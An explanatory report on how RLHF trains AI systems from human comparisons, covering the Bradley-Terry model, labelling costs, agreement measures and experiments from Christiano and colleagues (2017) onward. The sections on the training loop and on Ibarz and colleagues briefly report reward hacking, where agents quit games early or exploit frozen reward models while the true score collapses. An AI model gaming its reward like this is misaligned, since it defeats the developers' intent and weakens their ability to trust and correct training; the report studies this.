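# Learning from non-expert human feedback and the cost of human time in training AI agents

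## How human comparisons train an AI system, and what they cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two examples of that behaviour, such as two answers to a question or two short clips of a simulated robot walking, and say which is better. A second model learns from these choices to predict which behaviour people would prefer, and developers use its predictions to score the first system during training. They use the method for chatbots, image generators, game-playing programs and robots. People's time is expensive, and much research on RLHF aims to produce the same behaviour with less of it, or with people whose time costs less.

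*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the idea of learning from human feedback to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as to recent machine learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) identifies two independent papers from 2011 as the direct forerunner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, with contractors teaching an AI system Atari games and simulated robot movements.

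### The training loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, following a rule called its policy. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In a board game, the designer can write the reward in one line of code, giving one for a win and zero for a loss. Nobody knows how to write that line for a household robot or a helpful chatbot, and a rough attempt can go wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the reward as written but doesn't do what the designer wanted.

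People could demonstrate the right behaviour instead, but a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator. Some behaviours are also hard for anyone to demonstrate, such as those of a robot with many joints and a non-human shape. Judging is easier. As Lambert observes, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Kaufmann and colleagues give several reasons why having a person reward the agent directly rarely works: it takes too much effort, the agent has to wait for each reward, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. RLHF therefore uses human feedback to train a reward model, which then rewards the agent.

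1. The agent acts, and the system stores a record of what it did.
2. Software draws pairs from the record and shows them to a labeller, meaning anyone, paid or not, who supplies judgements. Each question is a comparison and each recorded answer is a label.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the labels: the behaviour people preferred should get the higher score.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score in place of the reward that nobody could write down. Its behaviour changes, which yields new pairs to compare.

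These steps can run at the same time. The agent can practise on thousands of episodes that no person sees, because the reward model scores all of them. For a chatbot, the agent is a language model and the behaviour is its answer to a prompt. The reward model is typically a second language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number.

Labels also become less useful as the agent improves. A reward model fitted only to an agent's clumsy early attempts is not trained on any examples of skilled behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues found that an agent trained only on comparisons collected at the start of training could end up doing bizarre things. For the same reason, developers of language models want comparisons between answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert calls the need for such "on-policy" data important but poorly documented.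 If he is right, developers cannot count on buying one set of labels and reusing it for every later model.

### From answers to scores

A labeller says "A" or "B", while the agent needs a number. The bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each behaviour has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

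P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(rA) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))), so only the gap between the scores matters. With equal scores the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, just as adding ten points to every chess player's rating would not change the predicted results of their games. A video clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over its length.

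Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice. Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the labeller picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the labeller picks B, it is 1.31, and the next update narrows the gap between the scores or reverses their order. Over many labels, the model learns which features of a behaviour go with a higher score. It can then score behaviours that nobody compared, and the method saves human time only because it can do this.

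The formula assumes that human mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, but people misclick and lose concentration on easy questions too. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% for even the most lopsided pair.

A single comparison provides little information, at most one bit, which is the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely beforehand. It provides less when the reward model could already have guessed the answer, and less again when the labeller makes mistakes. For an evenly balanced question, a labeller who is wrong 10% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits, and one who is wrong 25% of the time supplies only 0.19. To avoid asking questions with predictable answers, the learning system can use active query selection, which means picking the questions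 whose answers should teach it most, often those on which several copies of the reward model disagree.

A finer scale can carry more information. One with eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", can carry up to three bits per answer if all eight are equally likely. Some early language-model projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, reduced the answers to a two-way signal before fitting the reward model. The labellers may therefore have spent time on distinctions that training didn't use.

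### The price of a comparison

The cost of a set of human labels breaks down into a product and some additions:

cost = number of questions × time per question × hourly pay + recruiting + training + checking + computing.

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 comparisons, each takes 60 seconds, and labellers earn $20 an hour. The work takes about 167 hours and costs $3,333 in wages. If the answers are longer and each pair takes six minutes to read and judge, the same number of comparisons takes 1,000 hours and costs $20,000. If the one-minute comparisons need a professional paid $100 an hour, they cost $16,667.

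*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) distinguishes costs that depend on the person, the question, or the combination of the two. Multiplying average time by average pay underestimates the cost when the slow questions go to the best-paid people, which seems likely wherever hard questions go to specialists.

Training and checking labellers can take more time than the comparisons themselves, so an estimate of human time has to include both. Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks, and that a smaller one costs about $500,000. If all of that money went to labellers at $20 an hour, it would buy 25,000 hours, or 1.5 million one-minute comparisons. In practice, the buyer and the vendor first agree on long, detailed instructions. They then spend the first weeks on calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger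 share of the early batches than of the later ones.

Researchers have often not measured how long annotation takes. *FOCAL* (2023), a video dataset that records the time people took to draw and check their annotations, lists earlier studies of language tasks that measured effort in brackets, sentences or tokens. Many other studies assume that every label takes the same effort. *Optimal and Efficient Binary Questioning for Human-in-the-Loop Annotation* (2023) illustrates why the choice of measure matters. When a person confirms that three images all belong to a category, one "yes" yields three labels. The effort could be counted as one or three, but the person still has to look at all three images, so the real time most likely lies somewhere between. Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2022) point out in *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* that small questions may also add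 reading time when people jump between fragments of different texts.

### Label efficiency

Label efficiency means how few labels a method needs to reach a stated level of performance. Theorists call the number of labels required the label complexity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes two ways to use fewer labels. The learner can pick the most informative batch from a pool of unlabelled items, or the designer can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each question it asks.

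The usual evidence is a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of labels. Two methods can be compared vertically, at a fixed number of labels, or horizontally, at a fixed performance. Suppose that with 1,000 labels method A reaches a success rate of 70% and method B reaches 74%, and that B had already reached 70% with 400 labels. At 1,000 labels, B leads by four percentage points. At a 70% success rate, B needs 60% fewer labels, or equivalently is two and a half times as efficient. Both comparisons are correct, but the horizontal one sounds far more impressive, particularly where the curves flatten and a small gain in performance takes thousands of labels. It also depends heavily on the chosen performance level. If A never reaches 74%, B's saving at that level can't be calculated.

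The bottom axis is also a choice. It may count labels, bits, hours or dollars, and the most efficient method can change with the unit, so a claim that a method is "twice as efficient" means little unless the unit is known. If one method reaches the target with 1,000 comparisons of 90 seconds each and a rival takes 2,000 comparisons of 30 seconds, the first needs half as many labels but 25 hours of human time against the rival's 16.7. If the first uses labellers at $15 an hour and the rival depends on specialists at $60, the first is cheaper, at $375 in wages against $1,000.

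Many published curves can show only the number of labels, not the time spent giving them, because no person took part. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many studies test new algorithms with simulated feedback. They suggest that one reason is that real feedback is hard to collect, because researchers have to design an interface, cope with delays and deal with answers that vary in quality. A simulated labeller, a program that answers in place of a person, does not get tired and takes no measurable time over a hard question. Such a study can therefore show that a method asks fewer questions, but not that people can answer them as quickly as those of other methods.

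Label efficiency also differs from efficiency in using the agent's own experience, although writers call both "sample efficiency". In reinforcement learning, a sample is normally one step or episode of the agent's interaction with its environment. An agent might play for a thousand hours and learn from only a few hundred comparisons, using a lot of experience but little human time. This trade is often sensible because computing usually costs far less than human attention, and reward models exist largely to make it possible. Once computing costs nearly as much as the labels, though, removing more labels saves little money.

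### Who counts as a non-expert

Papers on human feedback often describe labellers as "non-experts", which can mean at least three things. A labeller may not know the subject, such as someone with no medical training who compares two answers about a drug interaction. A labeller may not know the environment, such as someone who has never played the game in the clips and does not know what earns points. Or a labeller may know nothing about machine learning and have no idea how their answers are used.

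These gaps do not always occur together. A cardiologist who compares a chatbot's answers about heart disease is an expert on the subject but probably a novice in machine learning. The gaps also differ in how much they cost to close. A few sentences of instruction may be enough to explain a simple game, and a labeller who only has to choose between two clips needs no knowledge of machine learning. Medical knowledge takes years to acquire, and hiring people who have it raises the hourly pay in the cost identity.

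Replacing an expert with a non-expert lowers the hourly pay but may raise the number of questions needed. Suppose an expert earns $60 an hour and is wrong 10% of the time, while a non-expert earns $15 an hour and is wrong 25% of the time, and both answer equally fast. The non-expert has to answer about 2.8 times as many questions to supply the same information, but still costs roughly 30% less per bit. This calculation assumes that errors are random. If the non-experts share a misconception, asking more of them only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

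### Measuring whether labellers agree

When no answer key exists, researchers often check labels by giving the same items to two people. The agreement rate is the share of items on which both give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it can mislead when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose two people screening messages for threats each mark 5% of them at random, without reading any. Both mark the same message 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and both leave it alone 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so they agree on 90.5% of the messages.

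Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement that two people would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each category, then

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when people agree less often than expected by chance. The two random screeners have a kappa of 0. If they still marked 5% each but agreed on 97% of the messages, their kappa would be 0.68. High raw agreement can also occur with a kappa near 0 in real data. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item of a health-care checklist, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.027 because nearly all the answers fell into one category.

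Researchers have not settled on a threshold for a good kappa. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* reports that researchers generally regard 0.6 or more as substantial agreement. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes a stricter scale by McHugh, in which 0.60 to 0.79 is only moderate agreement and strong agreement starts at 0.80.

For comparisons, chance agreement is about 50% as long as the software shuffles which behaviour appears on which side, so an agreement rate of 75% corresponds to a kappa of 0.5. Kappa can be low even when labellers are careful, because the two behaviours may be close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two careful labellers who independently judge a pair with a reward gap of 1 will agree only 61% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.21. Labels can also be wrong when kappa is high, since people who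 share a false belief will agree with each other.

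## Atari games and simulated robots taught by contractors, 2017

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind tried to use people's comparisons to train agents on tasks as hard as those that reinforcement learning could then solve. Earlier experiments had used human judgements on much simpler problems. The researchers also wanted to rely on ordinary users as labellers and to ask them as few questions as possible.

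The researchers chose eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right, and seven Atari video games. All fifteen tasks already had a reward written in code, either the game's score or a formula based on things like the robot's position and speed. They hid this reward from the agent and used it only to measure how well the agent had learned. Such a measurement is impossible in the situations where people need RLHF.

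To keep the reward hidden, the researchers blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score. They also stopped signalling to the agent when an episode had ended, because an agent whose simulation restarts every time it falls over can learn that falling is bad. In the robot tasks they removed a penalty for using too much force at the joints, because force isn't visible in a video.

### What the contractors did

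A contractor saw two clips, each one to two seconds long, and pressed an arrow key. Left and right chose a clip, up recorded a tie, and down meant "can't tell". The software discarded the "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. The instructions asked contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw, regardless of how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached.

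Contractors also received a description of each task, usually one or two sentences long. In Pong, knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle was good and missing it was bad. For the hopping robot, the first priority was for its central joint to move to the right, and the joint's height was the tiebreaker. Before judging an Atari game, contractors had to play it themselves for five minutes, because a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about.

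The contractors were non-experts in that they did not know the robot simulations or games beforehand and did not know how the learning algorithm worked. Judging Pong takes no professional knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether laypeople can replace doctors or programmers. The researchers who wrote the instructions knew what the hidden rewards measured. This meant a contractor could do well by applying a short rule that an expert had already worked out, but many tasks have no such rule.

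Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison. At that pace, the 700 comparisons they made for a robot task take 35 to 58 minutes, and the 5,500 for an Atari game take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues put the human time for their experiments at 30 minutes to five hours, so the Atari labellers must have averaged close to three seconds per comparison. That estimate also seems to cover only the time spent answering, since it leaves little for practice games, reading the instructions or waiting when the server occasionally ran out of clips.

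People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. For an Atari game, contractors made 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips. They saw 275,000 of the agent's 50 million training steps, or about 0.55%. At normal speed, that is about five hours of video out of 926.

The researchers spread the comparisons unevenly over the whole of training. The first 500 for each Atari game, and the first quarter for each robot task, showed an agent still acting at random. After that, the researchers requested fewer and fewer comparisons per hour. The early comparisons were meant to give the reward model a reasonable start, and the later ones to cover behaviour that appeared only once the agent had improved.

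### Choosing the length of a clip

Christiano and colleagues could have shown people still images, short clips or whole games. They found that with longer clips, the reward model learned more per clip but less per frame. People needed a while just to understand the scene in very short clips, so cutting these further saved little time. With longer clips, the time to answer grew roughly linearly with length. They tried to use the shortest clip for which this linear relationship held, and settled on 1.5 seconds for the robots and about 1.7 seconds for Atari.

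An example with invented numbers shows why this rule is sensible. Suppose an answer takes three seconds for any clip of up to 1.5 seconds, and that for longer clips the time grows in proportion to length. A half-second clip takes as long to judge as a 1.5-second clip but shows a third as much. A three-second clip takes six seconds to judge, but the agent learns less than twice as much from it as from a 1.5-second clip, so the labeller would do better to spend those six seconds answering two questions about 1.5-second clips.

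On the robot tasks, the researchers also tested the shortest possible clip, a single frame. Agents did much worse with the same number of labels, and people can compare two frames only slightly faster than two short clips. The paper has no table of answer times by clip length, so other researchers can't check where the curve bends or whether that point differs between tasks.

Earlier work had instead asked people to judge whole attempts at a task. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the agent performs a task from start to finish and the labeller says whether this attempt beats the best one so far. To choose the next attempt, the algorithm estimates how good the better of that attempt and the current best would be, allowing for the different things the labeller might want. It needed about 15 rankings each to learn to drive a car up a steep hill and to choose drug doses in a simulated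 cancer treatment.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) added an estimate of how often the user makes mistakes. The program learned to balance a pole after two comparisons on average and to ride a simulated bicycle after 15. It also taught Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot, to reach a target position, such as a raised hand, in 10 comparisons for an easier version of the task and 24 for a harder one.

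Christiano and colleagues say that they collected about two orders of magnitude more comparisons than these studies but used less than one order of magnitude more human time. The comparison counts roughly fit this claim, since 700 is 47 times 15 and 5,500 is 367 times 15. The claim about time is harder to check because a program stood in for the human judge in the benchmark tasks of both 2012 and 2014, so there were no human answers to time. If the number of comparisons rises a hundredfold and the total time less than tenfold, judging a whole attempt must take more than ten times as long as comparing two clips, or more than 30 to 50 seconds. That is believable for the bicycle, whose rides could last 30,000 steps, but less obviously so for the Nao, whose attempts lasted ten steps.

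The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. The earlier methods worked with a short numerical summary of each attempt, while the Atari agents had to learn from screen images. A couple of dozen yes-or-no answers probably would not have taught a reward model what matters in those images.

A labeller may dislike a long attempt because of one small part of it, as Akrour and colleagues noted in 2012, and a single verdict on the whole attempt does not identify that part. Akrour and colleagues added in 2014 that long demonstrations make ranking mistakes more likely. A verdict on a two-second clip narrows down what the labeller liked, but the clip may hide what happened before and after.

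### People against a simulated labeller

To see how much human imperfection mattered, the researchers also trained agents with a simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher hidden reward. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched those trained directly on the true reward, and agents trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward, giving the agent useful feedback sooner, which is known as reward shaping.

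On the robot tasks, 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 perfect simulated ones. The exception was Ant, a walking robot, which learned much better from human labels. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, so the people who wrote the instructions deserve part of the credit. The original reward included a similar bonus, but it worked less well.

The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. With 3,300 simulated labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it. On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. If 5,500 human labels train an agent as well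 as 3,300 perfect ones, imperfect labeling adds 2,200 comparisons per game, or two to three hours of work.

Christiano and colleagues give three possible reasons for the gap: contractors made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run by different standards, and they worked at an uneven pace. When many answers arrive in one afternoon, they cover only what the agent was doing then, and fewer are left for its later behaviour. Better scheduling could fix the uneven pace without any improvement in the contractors' judgement.

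The contractors' feedback differed notably from the simulated labeller's in two games. One was Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that presses buttons at random hardly ever overtakes, so it gets almost no points to learn from. Contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent was getting closer to passing a car. The simulated labeller had access to the exact score, but its preferences did not reflect progress that had not yet earned points. The agent trained by contractors beat one trained on the real score with the same learning algorithm, and did about as well as DQN, a different algorithm that copes better with this game.

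In Qbert, by contrast, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. This did not affect the simulated labels, which were based on the hidden reward instead of the clips. An experiment with only simulated labels would not have shown either the advantage in Enduro or the failure in Qbert.

### Thirty-six dollars of labour and twenty-five of computing

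In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues compared the costs of labels and computing. Training an Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine that cost $700 a month, or roughly $25 per run. Giving 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further reductions in labels were already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost nearly as much as the labels.

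The paper's figures support the conclusion. The total cost is $61. Halving the number of labels saves $18, or 30%, and halving it again saves only $9 more. A method that needed no labels would still cost $25, so better label efficiency could cut the total by at most 59%. Labels cost even less for a robot task, where 700 comparisons at the same wage cost between $4 and $7.

The conclusion depends heavily on the wage, however. At $45 an hour, five hours of labelling would cost $225, or 90% of the total. A method that needed a tenth of the labels would then cut the total from $250 to $47.50, saving 81%, compared with 53% at the minimum wage. Many professionals who now judge the answers of language models earn well above $45 an hour. Questions that take longer to answer also raise the cost of labelling, and few comparisons of written answers take as little as three seconds.

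The footnote also leaves out recruiting, instructions, scheduling and failed runs. It is best read as an estimate for very easy questions answered by very cheap labour, conditions that left little room for further savings.

### Which parts of the method saved human time

The researchers removed parts of their method one at a time to see what each contributed. They used simulated labels for these tests, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per game, and averaged the results over several runs.

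Collecting all the labels at the start led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study on nine games, found that agents can exploit flaws in even a well-trained reward model once labelling stops. The researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, the agents found loopholes that sharply raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, the labeller could mark a new trick as bad once it became common, and the researchers saw no lasting reward hacking. Someone therefore has to be available throughout training, even if only to answer a few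 questions an hour.

Choosing the contractors' questions selectively helped less than one might expect. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels. For every pair of clips shown to a contractor, their software examined ten candidate pairs and picked those on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues tried the same approach but dropped it because it was no better than random choice and slowed down the training of the reward model.

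Christiano and colleagues call their measure of disagreement a crude approximation. Ideally, the software would estimate how useful each answer would be rather than how uncertain the models are. Three models may disagree about a pair because the clips are strange or nearly equal, and the answer may then have little effect on what the agent learns to do. Such pairs may also take people longer to judge. Later researchers have developed better ways of choosing questions, so these early failures don't settle whether selecting questions helps.

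The researchers had chosen comparisons because people struggle to give consistent scores, but they also tested whether scores would work better if labellers could give them perfectly. To do this, they trained the reward model on the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that their exact values were hard to predict. On Atari, where the software reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

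### How much of the evidence comes from contractors

The paper's best-known result is a video of the hopping robot doing backflips. The robot learned them in less than an hour from 900 comparisons, without a hand-written reward. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, as they did for two other new behaviours. An author also provided the labels for two of the eight standard robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

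| Task | Comparisons for each task | Labellers | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard robot tasks | 700 | Contractors | From about 30 minutes |
| Reacher and Cheetah | 700 | An author | From about 30 minutes |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors | Up to about 5 hours |
| Backflip | 900 | Authors | Under an hour |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Authors | Under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Authors | About an hour |

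The non-expert contractors taught the agent only tasks that already had a reward, for which the researchers could write precise instructions. Labellers who had designed the algorithm taught the new behaviours, such as the backflip, and they knew exactly what they wanted to see. Contractors might well have taught the backflip too, since it is easy to recognise, but the paper does not test this. The researchers also judged the new behaviours by watching videos, because no score existed.

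Each task had only one run with human labels, compared with three or five for each simulated condition. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs that differ only in their random starting point, and Christiano and colleagues report that training on a learned reward tended to be less stable than training on the true one. In the hopping task, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. The overall finding that people are somewhat less efficient than a perfect labeller is fairly reliable because it rests on more than a dozen tasks. The results for individual tasks, including the good one on Ant and the bad one on Qbert, could partly be luck.

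### Live feedback from a trainer

Other researchers had people give feedback while the agent acted, instead of comparing pairs of clips. In TAMER, a 2009 framework, a trainer watches the agent and signals how good or bad its current behaviour is. The agent learns to predict these signals and always takes the action it predicts the trainer will rate highest. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended this to agents that learn from screen images. Because people need time to react, the software applied each signal to what the agent had done 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier.

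Fifteen minutes of such feedback produced an agent that played Atari Bowling better than people did, including many of its own trainers. Training took a few thousand steps of play on an ordinary laptop. Warnell and colleagues estimate that the clip method needs about ten million steps in a simulator while people are answering questions. A physical robot would wear out long before taking that many steps.

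Live signals are harder to interpret than comparisons. Trainers tend to stop praising an agent once it behaves well, and a system that treats praise as a fixed reward may then unlearn the good behaviour. An algorithm called COACH instead treats each signal as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than what the agent usually does. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) combined COACH with a neural network to make Deep COACH, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their agent learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edges of a room in the video game Minecraft, with fewer than 100 signals in 10 to 15 minutes.

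The trainer had to watch the whole time, so each signal took longer to give than a comparison. Fewer than 100 signals over 10 to 15 minutes works out to more than six to nine seconds per signal, longer than a contractor spent on a pair of clips. The total time was still shorter than for the 700 comparisons, but the tasks were much simpler, with three possible actions and a room of ten squares by ten. Both trainers had co-written the paper, and they slowed the game down to give themselves time to react. They left tests with non-experts to later work.

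An agent needs less experience to learn from live feedback than from comparisons of short sequences, but it can learn only while someone is watching, and nobody could supervise 926 hours of Atari play. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey of such methods, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) add that it is hard to tell whether a single movement by a many-jointed robot was good, whereas a labeller who compares short sequences can judge the outcome.

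### Adding an expert's demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that one person's comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. This is consistent with the speed of the 2017 contractors, who could answer 720 to 1,200 questions an hour. If 10% of their answers were wrong and each option was equally likely to be the better one, they would provide about 380 to 640 bits per hour.

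Comparisons also can't teach an agent about situations it never reaches. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to get through a long series of obstacles before it scores. Early clips show it failing in much the same way each time, so the labeller has no useful reason to prefer one clip over another. With comparisons alone, Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress on this game or on Private Eye.

Their solution was to have the agent first imitate recordings of an expert game tester, then improve through comparisons as before. In some runs, the software also created its own labels by pairing the expert's clips with the agent's early attempts and marking the expert's as better. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning again provided the human labels, up to 6,800 per game.

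Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, performance on even the worst of the nine games was better than on the median game with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. In Qbert, performance was better with demonstrations and 1,100 labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. However, most of these figures come from simulated labels, and the chart of human time counts only the comparisons, not the hours the tester spent playing. Those hours were probably few, since a fifth of a game's recordings was typically a single episode and already helped considerably. Still, part of the time saved came from replacing many non-expert answers with a little expert work.

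The results for human labels were also less encouraging than in the previous study. Human labels worked better than simulated ones only in BeamRider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Labellers seem to have tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent was heading in a promising direction. Similar labelling had helped in Enduro a year earlier, but this time it trapped agents in repetitive behaviour that scored nothing, because the reward model had learned to reward them simply for heading in that direction. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked the agent down for dying, which is reasonable but counted as an error because the game's score does not penalise death.

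## Labelling, picking or ranking: what is learned per second of human time

The 2017 contractors answered a comparison every few seconds, but each answer could give at most one bit of information. A labeller who has read several items could instead, for example, pick the best, rank them all or point out their faults. These answers give more information but take longer. One measure that accounts for both is the information rate, the expected number of bits learned per second of a labeller's time.

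Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, used this measure to compare three ways of asking people whether words have a positive connotation, like "healthy", or a negative one, like "scary". The labeller can:

- label a single word as positive or negative;
- pick the most positive (or most negative) word from a set, and label it;
- rank the whole set and mark where the positive words end.

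The researchers had experts' time in mind, but this particular task needs only fluent English.

### From an answer to a number of bits

The system represents each word by 300 numbers, which another program derived from how people use the word in text. Each word is a point in a 300-dimensional space, and the system must find a flat boundary that separates the positive words from the negative ones. A label shows only which side of the boundary a word is on. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues noticed that people rate words more strongly the further the words are from the boundary. The relationship is nearly linear, and they found the same pattern for the beauty of photographs and the age of faces. Picking or ranking words therefore reveals something about their distances from the boundary as well as which side they are on.

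Let s be a word's distance from the boundary, counted as negative on the negative side. The researchers assume that the chance of a person picking word i as the most positive in a set is

P(i) = exp(k·si) / (sum of exp(k·sj) over every word j in the set).

Here k measures how reliably people notice differences in distance. If k is zero they pick at random, and if it is large they nearly always pick the word with the highest s. Economists call this a logit choice model. For two words, it is the Bradley-Terry formula.

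For rankings, the researchers use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks. The labeller picks the most positive word, then the most positive of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these picks. Suppose k·s is 2, 1 and 0 for three words. The labeller has a 67% chance of picking the right word first and, after that, a 73% chance of picking the right word second, so the chance of a fully correct ranking is 49%. The model assumes that people judge the last words in a set as carefully as the first, although tired labellers may not.

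The system keeps an estimate of the boundary and of how uncertain that estimate is. A question's information gain is the amount by which the answer should reduce this uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. The system tries to ask the question with the highest

information rate = expected information gain / expected time to answer.

It chooses the words for a question by drawing several boundaries that fit the answers so far and looking for words on which the boundaries' predictions disagree. It avoids words such as "table", whose labels are hard to predict only because people are unsure how to label them.

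### The fewest questions and the least time

The accuracy results come from simulated labellers. For each word, a program drew a score from a normal distribution with the same average and spread as crowdworkers' ratings of that word in an earlier dataset. It then labelled, picked or ranked words by these scores. The time per question comes from a separate study of real people. The last column of this table multiplies the two before it, a calculation that is not in the paper.

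| Question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Seconds per question | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.37 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four words and label the choice | 468 | About 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the dividing line | 191 | About 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs 85% fewer questions than labelling and 59% fewer than picking, but it takes four minutes longer overall than picking. That difference is too small to establish that picking is faster, especially as the paper's text gives 196 rankings instead of 191. Still, asking far fewer questions gives ranking no clear time advantage over picking.

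All three formats worked better when the words were chosen carefully rather than at random, whereas choosing questions selectively had helped little in the Atari and robot tasks. With random words, the system needed more than 2,000 labels, about 700 picks or 315 rankings. Those 315 rankings would take 91 minutes, almost as long as 1,310 labels for carefully chosen words.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the expected number of questions, which is inversely proportional to the maximum number of bits in an answer. A label has two possible answers, or one bit. A pick from four words has eight, or three bits. A ranking of four words has 120 (24 orders times five places to put the dividing line), or up to 6.9 bits. The paper's table gives about 4.3 bits for a ranking, which doesn't fit its formula. In the simulations, labelling needed 2.8 times as many questions as picking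 and 6.9 times as many as ranking, close to the ratios between the lower limits.

### Timing people on words

For the timing study, the researchers recruited 101 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All of them lived in the UK or the US, had a degree and spoke English as their main language. Each answered 20 picking and 20 ranking questions, with sets of two to eight words, as well as some easy questions that tested whether they were paying attention. The average times in seconds fit two straight lines:

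picking time = 4.01 + 0.63 × number of words

ranking time = −0.32 + 4.41 × number of words.

An extra word adds little time to picking, because the labeller only has to glance at it, but it adds seven times as much to ranking, where the labeller has to find a place for it. These are only averages, and the number of words explains 11% of the variation in picking times and 37% in ranking times.

No one in the study labelled single words, so the 4.37 seconds per label must be an estimate. It matches the average of the two formulas' results for a set of one word, 4.64 and 4.09 seconds. All the savings depend on this figure. If people who only labelled could do it in three seconds, the time the fastest 2017 contractors took to compare two video clips, 1,310 labels would take 66 minutes, and picking would save 22% of the time instead of 47%.

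Ranking also produced more mistakes. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got an easy question wrong, which left 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. If a developer paid all 101 people but used only the answers of those who passed, the paid time would rise to about 62 minutes for picking and 88 for ranking. The simulation did not account for people being less careful when they rank, so the accuracy results don't reflect this difference.

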